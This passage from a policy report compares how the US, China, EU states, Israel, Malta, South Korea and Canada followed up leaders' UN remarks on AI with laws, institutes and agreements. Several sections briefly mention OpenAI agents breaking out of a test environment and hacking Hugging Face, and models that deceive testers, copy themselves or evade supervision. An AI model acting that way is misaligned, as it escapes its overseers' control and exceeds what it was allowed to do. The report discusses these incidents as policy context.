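Neither government has published the details needed to make the channel work. The fact sheet does not define an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but neither text includes that threshold. In mid-November the public statements still did not settle who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). American officials can warn Beijing only about incidents they know of, and developers' federal duty to report their work ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. That duty covered training and test results and did not mention incidents, but it regularly gave the government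 information from the laboratories.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on social media on 4 October, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Carter (2026) also named JD Vance and Scott Bessent as members in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

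Its job is to coordinate the federal government so that the United States leads in a technology that Trump called bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. He said it would protect and improve American lives. It is to consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, operators of critical infrastructure and the AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump did not say what powers it would have, and The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) found no details on oversight.

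The force is a new public body, one of the four forms of follow-through, but so far a thin one made up of senior people with other jobs, like Burnham's Cabinet committee. It matters mainly because it brings the intelligence services and a consumer regulator into a policy that Trump had until then presented almost entirely as a race.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen, where China hosted the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum on 18 and 19 November. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent had said he hoped the meeting would lead the two governments to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Biden had promised the General Assembly such testing three years earlier. Bessent also warned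 against illusions, because the two countries would keep competing for supremacy in AI.

On 19 November Trump told the assembled leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He objected in particular to global rules that might hold the technology back. At the same meeting, Xi called for the United States and China to deal with AI's security risks together and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

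The next day, however, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Voice of America reported that none of the written statements that followed the talks includes the military agreement.

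The agreement between Trump and Xi has no written text, so its scope is uncertain. Bessent spoke of military decisions in general. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, described a narrower understanding, that AI should not launch major strikes on its own, and noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The word "involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves every strike or one who approves a list of targets and leaves the drones to attack them. The 2024 Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing, so either can quote it to the other.

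The table lists the American statements and agreements of autumn 2026 by how firmly they were recorded. Even the written ones are announcements rather than treaties, and neither country's courts could enforce them.

| Date | Statement or agreement | How it stands | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Rejection of global control of AI | Said by Trump at the UN | Which proposals it rules out |
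| 25–26 September | US–China dialogue on AI | Written by both governments | Who attends, and what they may decide |
| 25–26 September | US–China incident channel | Written by both governments | What counts as an incident, who answers |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Written by Trump on social media | Powers and budget |
| 10 November | Exchange of methods for testing models | Said by Bessent, as an expectation | Whether China shares it |
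| 19 November | Opposition to "robust regulation" | Said by Trump in Shenzhen | Whether it covers rules at home |
| 20 November | People involved in military AI decisions | Said by Bessent on television | Scope, and any means of checking |

### Why reject global rules and agree narrow ones?

Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, distinguished the rejection of 22 September from the channel of 25 September. He wrote that the United States was committed to "diplomacy and dialogue" on super intelligence, but that this must not "drift toward global governance", and he took the same position in the Security Council. A global body could limit American companies and would give other governments a vote, whereas the telephone line to Beijing limits neither country and either side can stop answering it. The Center on International Cooperation called the arrangement narrow, and its narrowness is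 probably why Trump could accept it.

So a leader who rejects global rules may still agree to something smaller with a rival. Biden's government had done much the same with its talks in Geneva and the Lima statement. But the American case supports only a weak version of this lesson, because Trump's written agreement is to exchange information, and neither government's text forbids anyone to build or release anything. Nobody has written down the one understanding that would restrict behaviour, which concerns military decisions.

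Fear of AI may not be the main reason for the deal. It came in a package with an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade, and Treasury Secretary Bessent, who pushed for the channel, was also leading the trade talks. Both governments had reasons to want a successful visit, and a dialogue is easy to announce.

Burnham's Manchester Compact will be a harder test. It would bring the two rivals and the other G20 members under one set of principles, including outside checks on developers, but the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. Washington could accept the first principle, that people must be able to step in when a system goes wrong, since Bessent has said nearly the same. But the outside checks would apply to American laboratories, and Trump has opposed that kind of rule since his first day back in office.

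## France, Italy and Spain: national speeches and the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act binds any company that offers an AI model there, including American laboratories. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers of frontier models for breaking it. France, Italy and Spain helped negotiate the Act and are bound by it. In their main remarks on AI at the General Assembly, their leaders talked about ethics, jobs and independence from the great powers, and none warned of losing control of AI as plainly as Oliver Dowden did.

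### Rules for the most capable models

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. Companies would be barred from selling systems for social scoring, in which an authority rates people's behaviour, and would have to test and document systems for risky purposes, such as deciding whom to hire. Most other software would face few rules or none. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly, since the same model can draft a cover letter or a fraudulent email. During the negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments vote, added a chapter on such models, according to the Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025).

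The strictest duties in that chapter cover models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, can seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread through the many products built on a model. It presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and about half of outside estimates for GPT-4.

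The AI Act mentions loss of control in one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but impose no duties themselves. The official text, the European Commission's *Recital 110*, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the dangers that "international approaches" had identified. The same phrase is in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments endorsed five weeks before negotiators agreed the Act in December 2023, so wording from a declaration with no legal force passed into a binding law. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves and models that train other models, which is close to the process Andy Burnham described to MPs in 2026.

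Developers of these models must evaluate them before release, including by adversarial testing, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. To guide companies, the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice, which came out in July 2025. The drafting chairs call the code voluntary in a statement in *AI Act Documents*. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission that it does so by other means.

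The code is much more specific about loss of control than the Act is. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If a risk is too high, they must reduce it and reassess the model until the risk is acceptable. The Commission described the danger in similar terms that month in a press release quoted by ASIS International, a professional body for security managers.

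The code also sets deadlines for telling the authorities when a model may have helped cause a serious incident. A company has two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure, ten if somebody died, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of storage. OpenAI has signed the code, and its agents' hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to fall under the five-day rule. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a lawyer could argue that it does not cover a break-out from a test environment. The Council of Europe treaty has a similar gap.

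### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The Act became law in the summer of 2024, and its parts take effect in stages. In 2026 the Parliament and the Council amended it with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament's research service dates the adoption to 29 May, while *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) puts the Parliament's vote in June.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the amendment |
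|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
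| High-risk AI inside products that other safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses by sixteen months and for high-risk products by twelve. One reason was that the EU's standards bodies had not written the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August, and published the first standard in October 2026. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that Brussels had only gained time.

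The delays did not affect the rules for frontier models. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as originally planned. For newer models, the Commission can now demand information, carry out its own evaluations, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including the one the amendment added, so legislators made the Act stricter in one respect while giving companies more time on some rules.

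The revision of the AI Act partly shows how well a statute protects AI rules when the political mood changes. European governments, much like Washington, had become more interested in growth and less in regulation. But changing the Act required a Commission proposal and the agreement of two legislatures, which took about six months. The changes delayed some rules and left the frontier duties intact, whereas Trump ended Biden's reporting duty on his first day in office.

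### What the three governments wanted in Brussels

An EU regulation applies in all 27 member states, including those whose governments disliked it. The fact that the AI Act applies in France is therefore weak evidence of what Emmanuel Macron wanted. The position his officials took during the negotiations is better evidence.

In June 2023 the Parliament called for binding duties on the developers of "foundation models", its name for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy resisted. In a joint paper in November, two weeks after endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a description of each model, including its abilities and limits, and would face no fines at first. The three governments argued that the danger came from how people applied AI, not from the technology itself, and that untested rules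 would hold back European companies.

They had in mind companies such as Mistral, a French developer only a few months old that hoped to compete with OpenAI, and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, campaigned against strict rules.

The argument for regulating uses is reasonable for many risks. A model that helps sort job applications is dangerous mainly because an employer might rely on it to reject people unfairly, and a regulator can inspect the employer. The argument is much weaker for loss of control. If a model deceives its testers or copies itself, the problem arises at the developer, perhaps before any customer has used the model. A rule about customers' uses would not have covered the tests from which OpenAI's agents broke out.

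Spain opposed France, Germany and Italy, or at least acted as a mediator. It held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023, so its officials had to find a text that both the governments and the Parliament could accept. Carme Artigas, the Spanish minister of state who led the talks, reached a deal on 8 December after three days of negotiation. The deal kept binding duties for the most capable models, with a code of practice to help companies comply. France, Germany and Italy could claim partial credit for the code, but they had tried to avoid the threat of fines behind it.

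Three days later Macron said in Toulouse that Europe could regulate faster and harder than its competitors, but would then be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. French officials held out for several more weeks before all member governments endorsed the text in February 2024.

### Spain's offer to host an agency

Pedro Sánchez, the Spanish prime minister, spoke to the General Assembly on 20 September 2023, midway through Spain's presidency of the Council of the European Union. He said that AI's vast possibilities did not outweigh its "barely concealed risks", which he did not specify. He promised money and expertise to the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy and offered to host the headquarters of "the future international artificial intelligence agency".

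No government had agreed to create such an agency. The day before, António Guterres had mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites, as one of several models for a possible new body, and had left the decision to the member states. They later chose a scientific panel and a regular dialogue instead, neither of which has inspectors or needs the kind of headquarters Sánchez had in mind. He gave up nothing by making the offer, which depended on agreement among many other governments and lapsed through no fault of Spain's.

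Spain already had its own agency by then. Its parliament had authorised the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of AI (AESIA) at the end of 2021, and in December 2022 the government had chosen A Coruña to host it. Ministers approved its statute on 22 August 2023, four weeks before the speech, and it began work in 2024. It was the first body of its kind in the EU. Officials had prepared it with the coming Act in mind, since every member state would need someone to enforce the rules.

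AESIA checks how companies and public bodies in Spain use AI, but under the Act only the Commission supervises frontier models. Once the rules for high-risk uses apply, AESIA could investigate a Spanish company that used an American model to choose whom to hire, but the Commission would handle an unsafe tendency in the model itself. In March 2025 the Spanish cabinet also approved a draft law with fines for companies that fail to label AI-generated content.

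### Meloni, the human intellect and the Italian law

Giorgia Meloni addressed the Assembly on the same day as Sánchez and said much more about AI. She argued that earlier machines had replaced physical work so that people could turn to intellectual and organisational tasks, but that the human intellect was now at risk of replacement, with consequences that "could be devastating particularly for the job market". She expected wealth and power to end up with fewer people. She also said that technology was advancing much faster than "our capacity to manage its effects", and the effects she described were economic rather than a loss of control over AI.

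Meloni asked for global mechanisms to keep AI within ethical limits. She used the term "algorethics", meaning ethics for algorithms, popularised by Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and theologian. She promised to put the subject at the centre of Italy's 2024 G7 presidency.

Meloni kept that promise. She invited Pope Francis to the G7 leaders' summit in Apulia in June 2024, and he became the first pope to take part in one. He spoke about AI and called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The leaders promised an action plan on AI in the workplace, and their labour ministers adopted one in Cagliari that September. The plan closely followed the main worry in her speech, but it is a declaration by a small group of rich countries, so it fell short of the global mechanisms she had asked for.

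At home, Meloni's cabinet approved an AI bill in April 2024, seven months after the speech, and the Senate gave it final approval in September 2025. No other EU country had by then passed a general AI law of its own. Some of its provisions read almost like an answer to the passage on the human intellect:

- Lawyers, architects and other professionals may use AI only for support tasks, with human intellectual work predominant, and must tell their clients about it.
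- Judges alone interpret the law, weigh the evidence and decide cases.
- Employers must inform workers when they use AI, and the labour ministry runs an observatory on its effects on jobs.
- Anyone who causes unjust harm by spreading faked AI images, video or audio can go to prison for one to five years.

The law also made two existing agencies, one for digital services and one for cybersecurity, the national authorities under the AI Act. It allowed up to €1 billion of public investment in companies working on AI and related technologies. It has no rules on losing control of a frontier model, and these would have been difficult to add because the EU has already set the duties of frontier model developers.

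Of the three countries, Italy is the best example of a speech that preceded a similar law. The resemblance does not prove that the speech led to the bill. The government would have had to name its authorities under the Act anyway, and Meloni's views on work and human dignity probably shaped both texts. The speech would still have helped an observer in 2023 guess what an Italian AI law would contain, but it would have been a poor guide to Italy's position in Brussels. Two months after the speech, the same government argued there against binding duties for the companies that build the models.

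### Macron from 2018 to 2026

Macron had called for common rules on AI at the Assembly as early as 2018. France and Canada followed this up in June 2020 by launching the Global Partnership on AI, with thirteen other founding members, to bring experts and governments together. It commissioned studies but had no power to make rules. Macron did not attend the 2023 debate, when AI became a common subject.

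Emmanuel Macron's speech of 22 September 2026, his last to the Assembly as president, was mostly about war and international law. On AI, he said that every region should have its own computing power, language models and ability to examine the systems it uses. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), he said "We must build the capacity to audit these models" rather than depend on a few private companies. He acknowledged that a race to build frontier models had begun and said France meant to take part.

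Macron wanted countries that did not wish to become a "vassal" of the United States or China to build an open-source frontier model together, according to Ya Libnan's *Macron urges world to ‘stand firm’ against ‘abuse of power by empires’* (2026). They would pool their computing power and investment, according to *Макрон призова за алтернативен изкуствен интелект* (2026) in the Bulgarian newspaper ДУМА.

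The two proposals work well together on auditing, because outside researchers can examine an open model far more thoroughly than one they can only query over the internet. They conflict on loss of control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can copy them, and nobody can recall the copies if testers later find that the model tends to evade supervision. The Commission's power to withdraw a model would have little effect in that case. Macron's main concern was dependence on foreign companies, and an open model is a sensible answer to that.

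In the weeks around the speech, Macron called several times for international rules. At the G7 summit in June he had asked for stronger regulation and warned about the effects on democratic societies, according to DPA's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026). France brought AI before the Security Council on 23 September. Two days later, next to Pope Leo XIV at the Élysée Palace, he called for an "international organisation" for AI, according to Noovo Info's *IA* (2026). Sánchez had offered to host a similar body three years earlier.

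On 9 November Macron gathered about fifty heads of government, laboratory leaders and researchers, in Paris and online. He then set out three priorities, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026): independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. The resulting declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes a commitment to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It overlaps with the Manchester Compact that Burnham proposed three weeks later.

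This was a considerable change from November 2023, when French officials wanted developers to regulate themselves. Three years later Macron wanted outsiders to assess the models and developers to be accountable for them, which is roughly what the AI Act and its code already require in Europe. In the meantime, OpenAI's break-out and the spread of AI-assisted cyberattacks had made the danger more obvious. France also had less to lose from stricter international rules because its companies already had to follow the European ones.

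France's aim of strengthening its own position stayed the same. In 2023 it resisted rules that might hurt Mistral, and in 2026 Macron asked for audits and shared models that would make France less dependent on American companies. His support for regulation seems to have depended on whether it served that aim. He may also have sincerely changed his mind about the risks, which the public record does not rule out.

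### The French institute

France had an institute for auditing AI models before Macron's last UN speech. The government announced the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI, or INESIA, at the end of January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit. It brings together staff from the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government team of digital regulation experts. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise department steer it. France had already promised in Seoul in 2024 to work on AI safety with other governments' institutes, so its plan for an institute predates the speech by at least two years.

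ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes four areas of work that the institute presented on 7 December 2026: cyberattacks, AI agents, dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, and manipulation of information. All are mainly about misuse. Work on loss of control would most likely fall under AI agents, but ANSSI says the aim there is to measure how far models can contribute to an attack on a computer system. In 2027 the institute plans to follow up on the diagnosis of incidents and cooperate more with its foreign counterparts, both of which could help if an agent escaped from a laboratory.

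INESIA's budget is hard to find. The institute pools people from existing bodies, which presumably pay most of them, so it is unclear how much new money, if any, France has put into AI safety. By contrast, Macron gave a precise sum for the private investment he announced at the Paris summit. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes the institute as a way for a country far behind in building models to gain influence through safety.

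French legislation has moved more slowly than the president. On 14 October 2026 Macron devoted a whole defence council, the meeting where he decides military and security policy with senior ministers, to AI. Loupia (2026) pointed out in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* that the National Assembly had by then still not debated the cybersecurity bill that would put security duties on companies, nearly two years after the EU's deadline.

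### Did the law come before the speeches?

The AI Act's development mostly preceded these leaders' UN speeches. The Commission appointed an expert group on AI in June 2018, three months before Macron's first UN remarks on AI, and Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation in 2019 when she was seeking the Commission's presidency. When Meloni and Sánchez spoke in 2023, the proposal was more than two years old and the Parliament had already voted for duties on general-purpose models, so their speeches could not have caused these steps.

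Malta's prime minister told the same Assembly that fears of machines taking over were a media scare, yet Malta is bound by the same Act as Italy and Spain. The Act would very probably look the same if Meloni and Sánchez had said nothing about AI in New York, so it should not count as follow-through on any one leader's speech. Crediting all 27 member states with a binding law on frontier AI would count one decision 27 times.

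The claim that law came before the speeches is weaker in other cases. Italy's law came two years after Meloni's speech. The phrase about control in the Act's recital came from a summit declaration, though that was a text negotiated by diplomats rather than a leader's speech. In Spain and France, however, the national bodies came before the speeches that seem to call for something like them, and Macron's international proposals of 2026 came after the Act and resemble it.

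These countries also have a better record on binding law than their speeches suggest. France and Italy are subject to the AI Act, whose frontier duties they tried to weaken, while Britain has no statute on frontier AI, although its leaders warned most directly about loss of control. Macron leaves office in May 2027. His successor could abandon the Paris Call without anyone's consent, but could change the AI Act only with the agreement of the Commission, the Parliament and a large majority of the other governments.

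## Israel, Malta, South Korea and Canada: strong and weak speeches set against later policy

One law on AI covers all 27 EU countries, whatever their leaders said at the UN. Governments elsewhere had to decide for themselves, so they are better evidence of whether a speech leads to a policy. Israel, South Korea and Canada took very different positions in the 2023 General Debate, and Malta, an EU member, is a useful comparison. Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel warned that machines might one day control people. Robert Abela, Malta's prime minister, blamed the media for spreading such fears. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea offered to host a forum, and Canada's ambassador, Bob Rae, mentioned AI in part of one sentence. Over the next three years, South Korea did the most about AI safety and Israel did the least.

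### Netanyahu's six minutes on AI

Netanyahu spoke on 22 September 2023, the same day as Oliver Dowden. Most of the speech was about a possible peace with Saudi Arabia and the threat from Iran, but the last six minutes were about AI, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. Earlier that week he had discussed AI in California with Elon Musk, the owner of X. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on the most advanced AI, joined part of the conversation. In his UN speech, Netanyahu repeated some of the arguments he had made in California.

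Netanyahu began by saying that people took centuries to adapt to the agricultural revolution and decades to adapt to the industrial one, but might have only a few years to adapt to AI. He warned of manipulation, lost jobs, crime and hacking, and then of AI-driven wars on an unimaginable scale. He said there was "perhaps" a greater threat, which was that "self-taught machines" might one day be in charge of people. He was the only head of government among the 2023 speakers sorted above to warn plainly of losing control. Dowden also did so, but he was a deputy prime minister.

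He spent longer on the benefits, including longer lives, clean energy, an end to hunger and space exploration, and admitted that it sounded like a John Lennon song. He also told the Assembly that a handful of nations would lead AI development and that Israel was already among them.

Netanyahu wanted the leading nations, "however competitive", to deal with the dangers quickly and together. He did not propose a treaty or an agency, or promise any action by Israel. By contrast, Giorgia Meloni had said two days earlier that Italy would put AI at the centre of its G7 presidency, a commitment that could later be checked.

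The UN News report *Israel on the cusp of historic peace with Saudi Arabia, Netanyahu announces* mentions "grave dangers" from AI and quotes his line about utopia and dystopia, but leaves out his warning about self-taught machines. A researcher relying on that summary would group Israel with the many countries that expressed general concern.

### Did he return to the warning?

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, fifteen days after Netanyahu's speech. He did not repeat his warning about AI in either of his next two speeches to the Assembly.

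Netanyahu (2024), in *Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's speech at the UN General Assembly*, mentioned AI twice, once as a field in which Israel and Saudi Arabia could cooperate and once in a joke about King Solomon's claim that there is nothing new under the sun. In 2023 he had cited Moses's choice between a blessing and a curse, and had said that AI would help decide which of them the world got. In 2024 he reminded the Assembly of that choice and showed his map of the blessing again, but now the curse was Iran, the blessing was peace with the Arab states, and AI was no longer part of the comparison.

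*Prime Minister Netanyahu's 2025 UN General Assembly Speech* mentions AI once, in a list of Israeli technologies that Arab and Muslim countries could gain by working with Israel. The United Nations summary of the speech includes medicine, science and defence from that list but omits AI.

In 2026 Netanyahu invited any remaining "moral cowards" to leave the hall and then turned to Iran's nuclear programme. PBS News' *Israeli Prime Minister Netanyahu addresses 2026 UN General Assembly* (2026) likewise described the speech as being about Iran and the delegates who had walked out. Reporters could easily have left out a short mention of AI, but they would have been less likely to leave out another six minutes on it in a week when most delegations were discussing the subject.

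### What Israel did

Israel had started on an AI policy well before the warning. In August 2021 the government told its innovation ministry to draw up a national plan, and in November 2022 the ministry published a draft policy on regulation and ethics. In December 2023, three months after the speech, it issued the final version with the justice ministry, keeping the draft's main idea of having no general AI law. Each regulator would handle AI in its own field, preferably through guidance, technical standards and self-regulation, and a coordination centre would keep the regulators consistent.

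The ministries listed the problems they expected from companies' use of AI, including discrimination, privacy, safety and a lack of human oversight. Oversight here means that a person can review a refused loan or a rejected job application. The policy has no measures aimed at the different danger Netanyahu had described, of machines ending up in charge of people.

Israel has not followed the policy with a general AI law. Its closest equivalent to a binding AI rule is an amendment to its privacy law, in force since August 2025, which allows much larger fines and also applies to companies that feed personal data into AI systems. In September 2024 the government announced 500 million shekels (about $133 million) for the second phase of its national AI programme, mainly for research, computing power and skilled staff. There is little evidence of public money set aside for AI safety.

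In 2025 the government created a national AI directorate in Netanyahu's office, mainly to speed up the development and use of AI and keep Israel among the leading countries. The directorate counts as a new public body, but its purpose is closer to the boast in the 2023 speech than to the warning.

Israel's policy on AI in war also diverged from its prime minister's speech, which had warned of AI-driven wars. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and Israel was one of eleven countries that abstained. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The army replied that the system was a database to help its analysts and did not choose targets. Even by the army's account, Israel was using AI in war within months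 of the speech.

Israel did better on international agreements, endorsing both summit texts that mention control and signing the Council of Europe treaty. If Israel ratifies the treaty, Israeli companies could face duties under it, but the treaty's exemption for national defence would still cover a system like Lavender.

### Malta's dismissal and its European duties

Abela also spoke on 22 September 2023. He said it could often seem that society had lost control and "the technology itself is in charge", and that generative AI might make that seem truer than ever. He then complained of "deluded media headlines about the machines taking over", which he said spread fear about jobs and made people feel useless. The speech was meant to calm people, although a search of the transcripts for "lost control" would find it.

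Abela argued that AI would change every part of society and that the change could be good if leaders took the right decisions, so trying to turn the clock back was pointless. Malta already had six AI pilot projects, in areas from healthcare to traffic management. He did not oppose rules, and he supported more international cooperation, saying there was a limit to what a small country could do alone.

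This was consistent with Malta's record. The government had spent years trying to attract technology companies, and in 2018 it founded the Malta Digital Innovation Authority to certify new technologies. That year it also looked into a citizenship test for robots. The six pilot projects came from the 2019 national AI strategy, which presented the island as a place to launch AI products.

Malta now has binding rules on AI because it belongs to the EU. In February 2024, five months after the speech, its government endorsed the AI Act along with the other member states. The Digital Innovation Authority now helps enforce the Act in Malta, alongside the data protection commissioner. Like Spain's agency, the Authority does not supervise frontier models.

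If Malta were outside the EU, its history suggests it would have chosen something lighter, perhaps voluntary certificates.

### Yoon's forum and the South Korean law

Yoon addressed the Assembly on 20 September 2023. In his remarks on AI, he discussed institutions and named no danger. He said South Korea would host a "Global AI Forum" to support the creation of an international organisation under the UN, and would work with the advisory body that António Guterres was about to appoint.

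His government kept this modest promise, which it could do without anyone's help. The AI Global Forum met in Seoul on 22 May 2024, alongside the ministers' day of the AI summit. The wider aim of creating an international organisation depended on the other member states.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 as part of a state electronics research institute. Yoon's government had announced the plan around the time of the Seoul summit. The institute's remit includes loss of control, a subject Yoon had not raised at the UN.

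Yoon had much less to do with the law that followed. A parliamentary subcommittee had approved an early version in February 2023, seven months before the speech, but the bill lapsed when parliament's term ended in May 2024. The new parliament merged nineteen bills into one. Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and parliament impeached him on 14 December, which suspended his powers. On 26 December parliament passed the AI Basic Act by an overwhelming majority, and it is unlikely to have done so for his sake.

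The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its main duties are these:

- Companies must tell users in advance that a product relies on generative AI, and must label what it produces. The labels have to be especially clear on deepfakes.
- Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as healthcare, hiring, lending and energy, must manage the risks, be able to explain the results and make sure that people supervise the system.
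- Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, keep watch for safety incidents and report to the science ministry.
- Large foreign companies with no office in the country must appoint a representative there.

The third duty concerns frontier AI. It applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order and ten times the EU's. The government added further conditions by decree, and when the law took effect, officials said they knew of no model that met them all. The Act does not mention loss of control, but a developer that honestly assessed the risks of a very capable model would have to consider it. AI used only for defence or national security is exempt.

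Enforcement is gentle. The science ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, whereas the EU's maximum for frontier developers is at least €15 million. The Korean fine is negligible for a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, so the ministry's power to give orders matters more. The ministry also promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year, so the earliest possible fine is in January 2027.

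Light as it is, the Act gives the safety institute a legal basis, which its British and American counterparts lack.

### Lee's speeches in 2025 and 2026

Lee Jae Myung won the election held after Yoon's removal and took office in June 2025. In September he told the General Assembly that he wanted "AI for all", according to Digital Watch. He said people who let the changes of the AI era drag them along would face a dystopia of polarisation, inequality and human rights abuses, while those who prepared could use AI to build prosperity. That week he also chaired a Security Council meeting on AI.

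Lee spoke again on 22 September 2026. The speech was mostly about North Korea, but it also covered several other topics and included a call for broader cooperation on AI, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows efforts to help swiftly resume US-N. Korea dialogue* (2026). *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* reported that other leaders that day talked about safeguards and control, while Lee was concerned that countries would share the benefits of AI unevenly. He said South Korea would set up a global AI hub, where international organisations, development banks, companies and universities would apply AI to problems such as climate change, health and food security.

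Both of Lee's speeches would count under inequality and benefits in the categories used for the 2023 speeches. Neither report of them contains a warning about machines that people cannot stop. This is consistent with his government's aim of making South Korea one of the world's top three in AI. It asked parliament for 10.1 trillion won for AI in the 2026 budget, about three times the previous year's figure, mostly for industry, computing power and research. South Korea wrote its safety rules as part of a plan to develop AI, and the same statute covers both.

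### Canada's single sentence

Rae spoke on 26 September 2023, the last day of the debate. His only remark on AI was that Canadians were "also concerned about artificial intelligence, foreign interference, misinformation, and disinformation".

The sentence gives little idea of what Canada was doing about AI. Canada had adopted one of the first national AI strategies in 2017. Since 2020 federal departments have had to assess the effects of automated systems before using them to make decisions about people. An AI bill had been before Parliament since June 2022. On 27 September 2023, the day after Rae's speech, François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, launched a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build or run generative AI systems. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, and the telephone company Telus were among the first to sign. Ministers could have used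 the General Debate to announce the code, but evidently they did not think of it or did not think it worth the time.

Canada had an unusual reason to take AI safety seriously. Two founders of modern AI, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, built their research groups in Montreal and Toronto respectively. In 2023 both warned publicly that AI might escape human control. Any Canadian minister who wanted advice on AI would have heard from them or their former students.

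In April 2024 Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, announced C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing power and C$50 million, about 2% of the total, for a Canadian AI Safety Institute. The institute opened that November. Its funding was still several times what the US Congress had given the American institute for 2024.

The bill was the more ambitious part of Canada's policy. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, with penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, and more for the worst offences. Critics objected that it left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so Parliament would be voting on duties without knowing who had them. In November 2023 Champagne proposed amendments that would have extended the Act to general-purpose models. But the government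 had put the Act in the same bill as a reform of privacy law, and the combined bill stalled in committee.

Canada's AI bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025, the day Trudeau announced his resignation. South Korea's early draft had also lapsed eight months before, and the new Korean parliament revived it within the year. But Evan Solomon, whom Mark Carney appointed as Canada's first AI minister, said in June 2025 that Canada should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation, and that the government would not bring back the old bill in full.

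Canada remained concerned, however, and in September 2026 it backed the Finnish and Norwegian declaration calling for AI to remain under human control. Andy Burnham declined to sign it.

### What four countries can show

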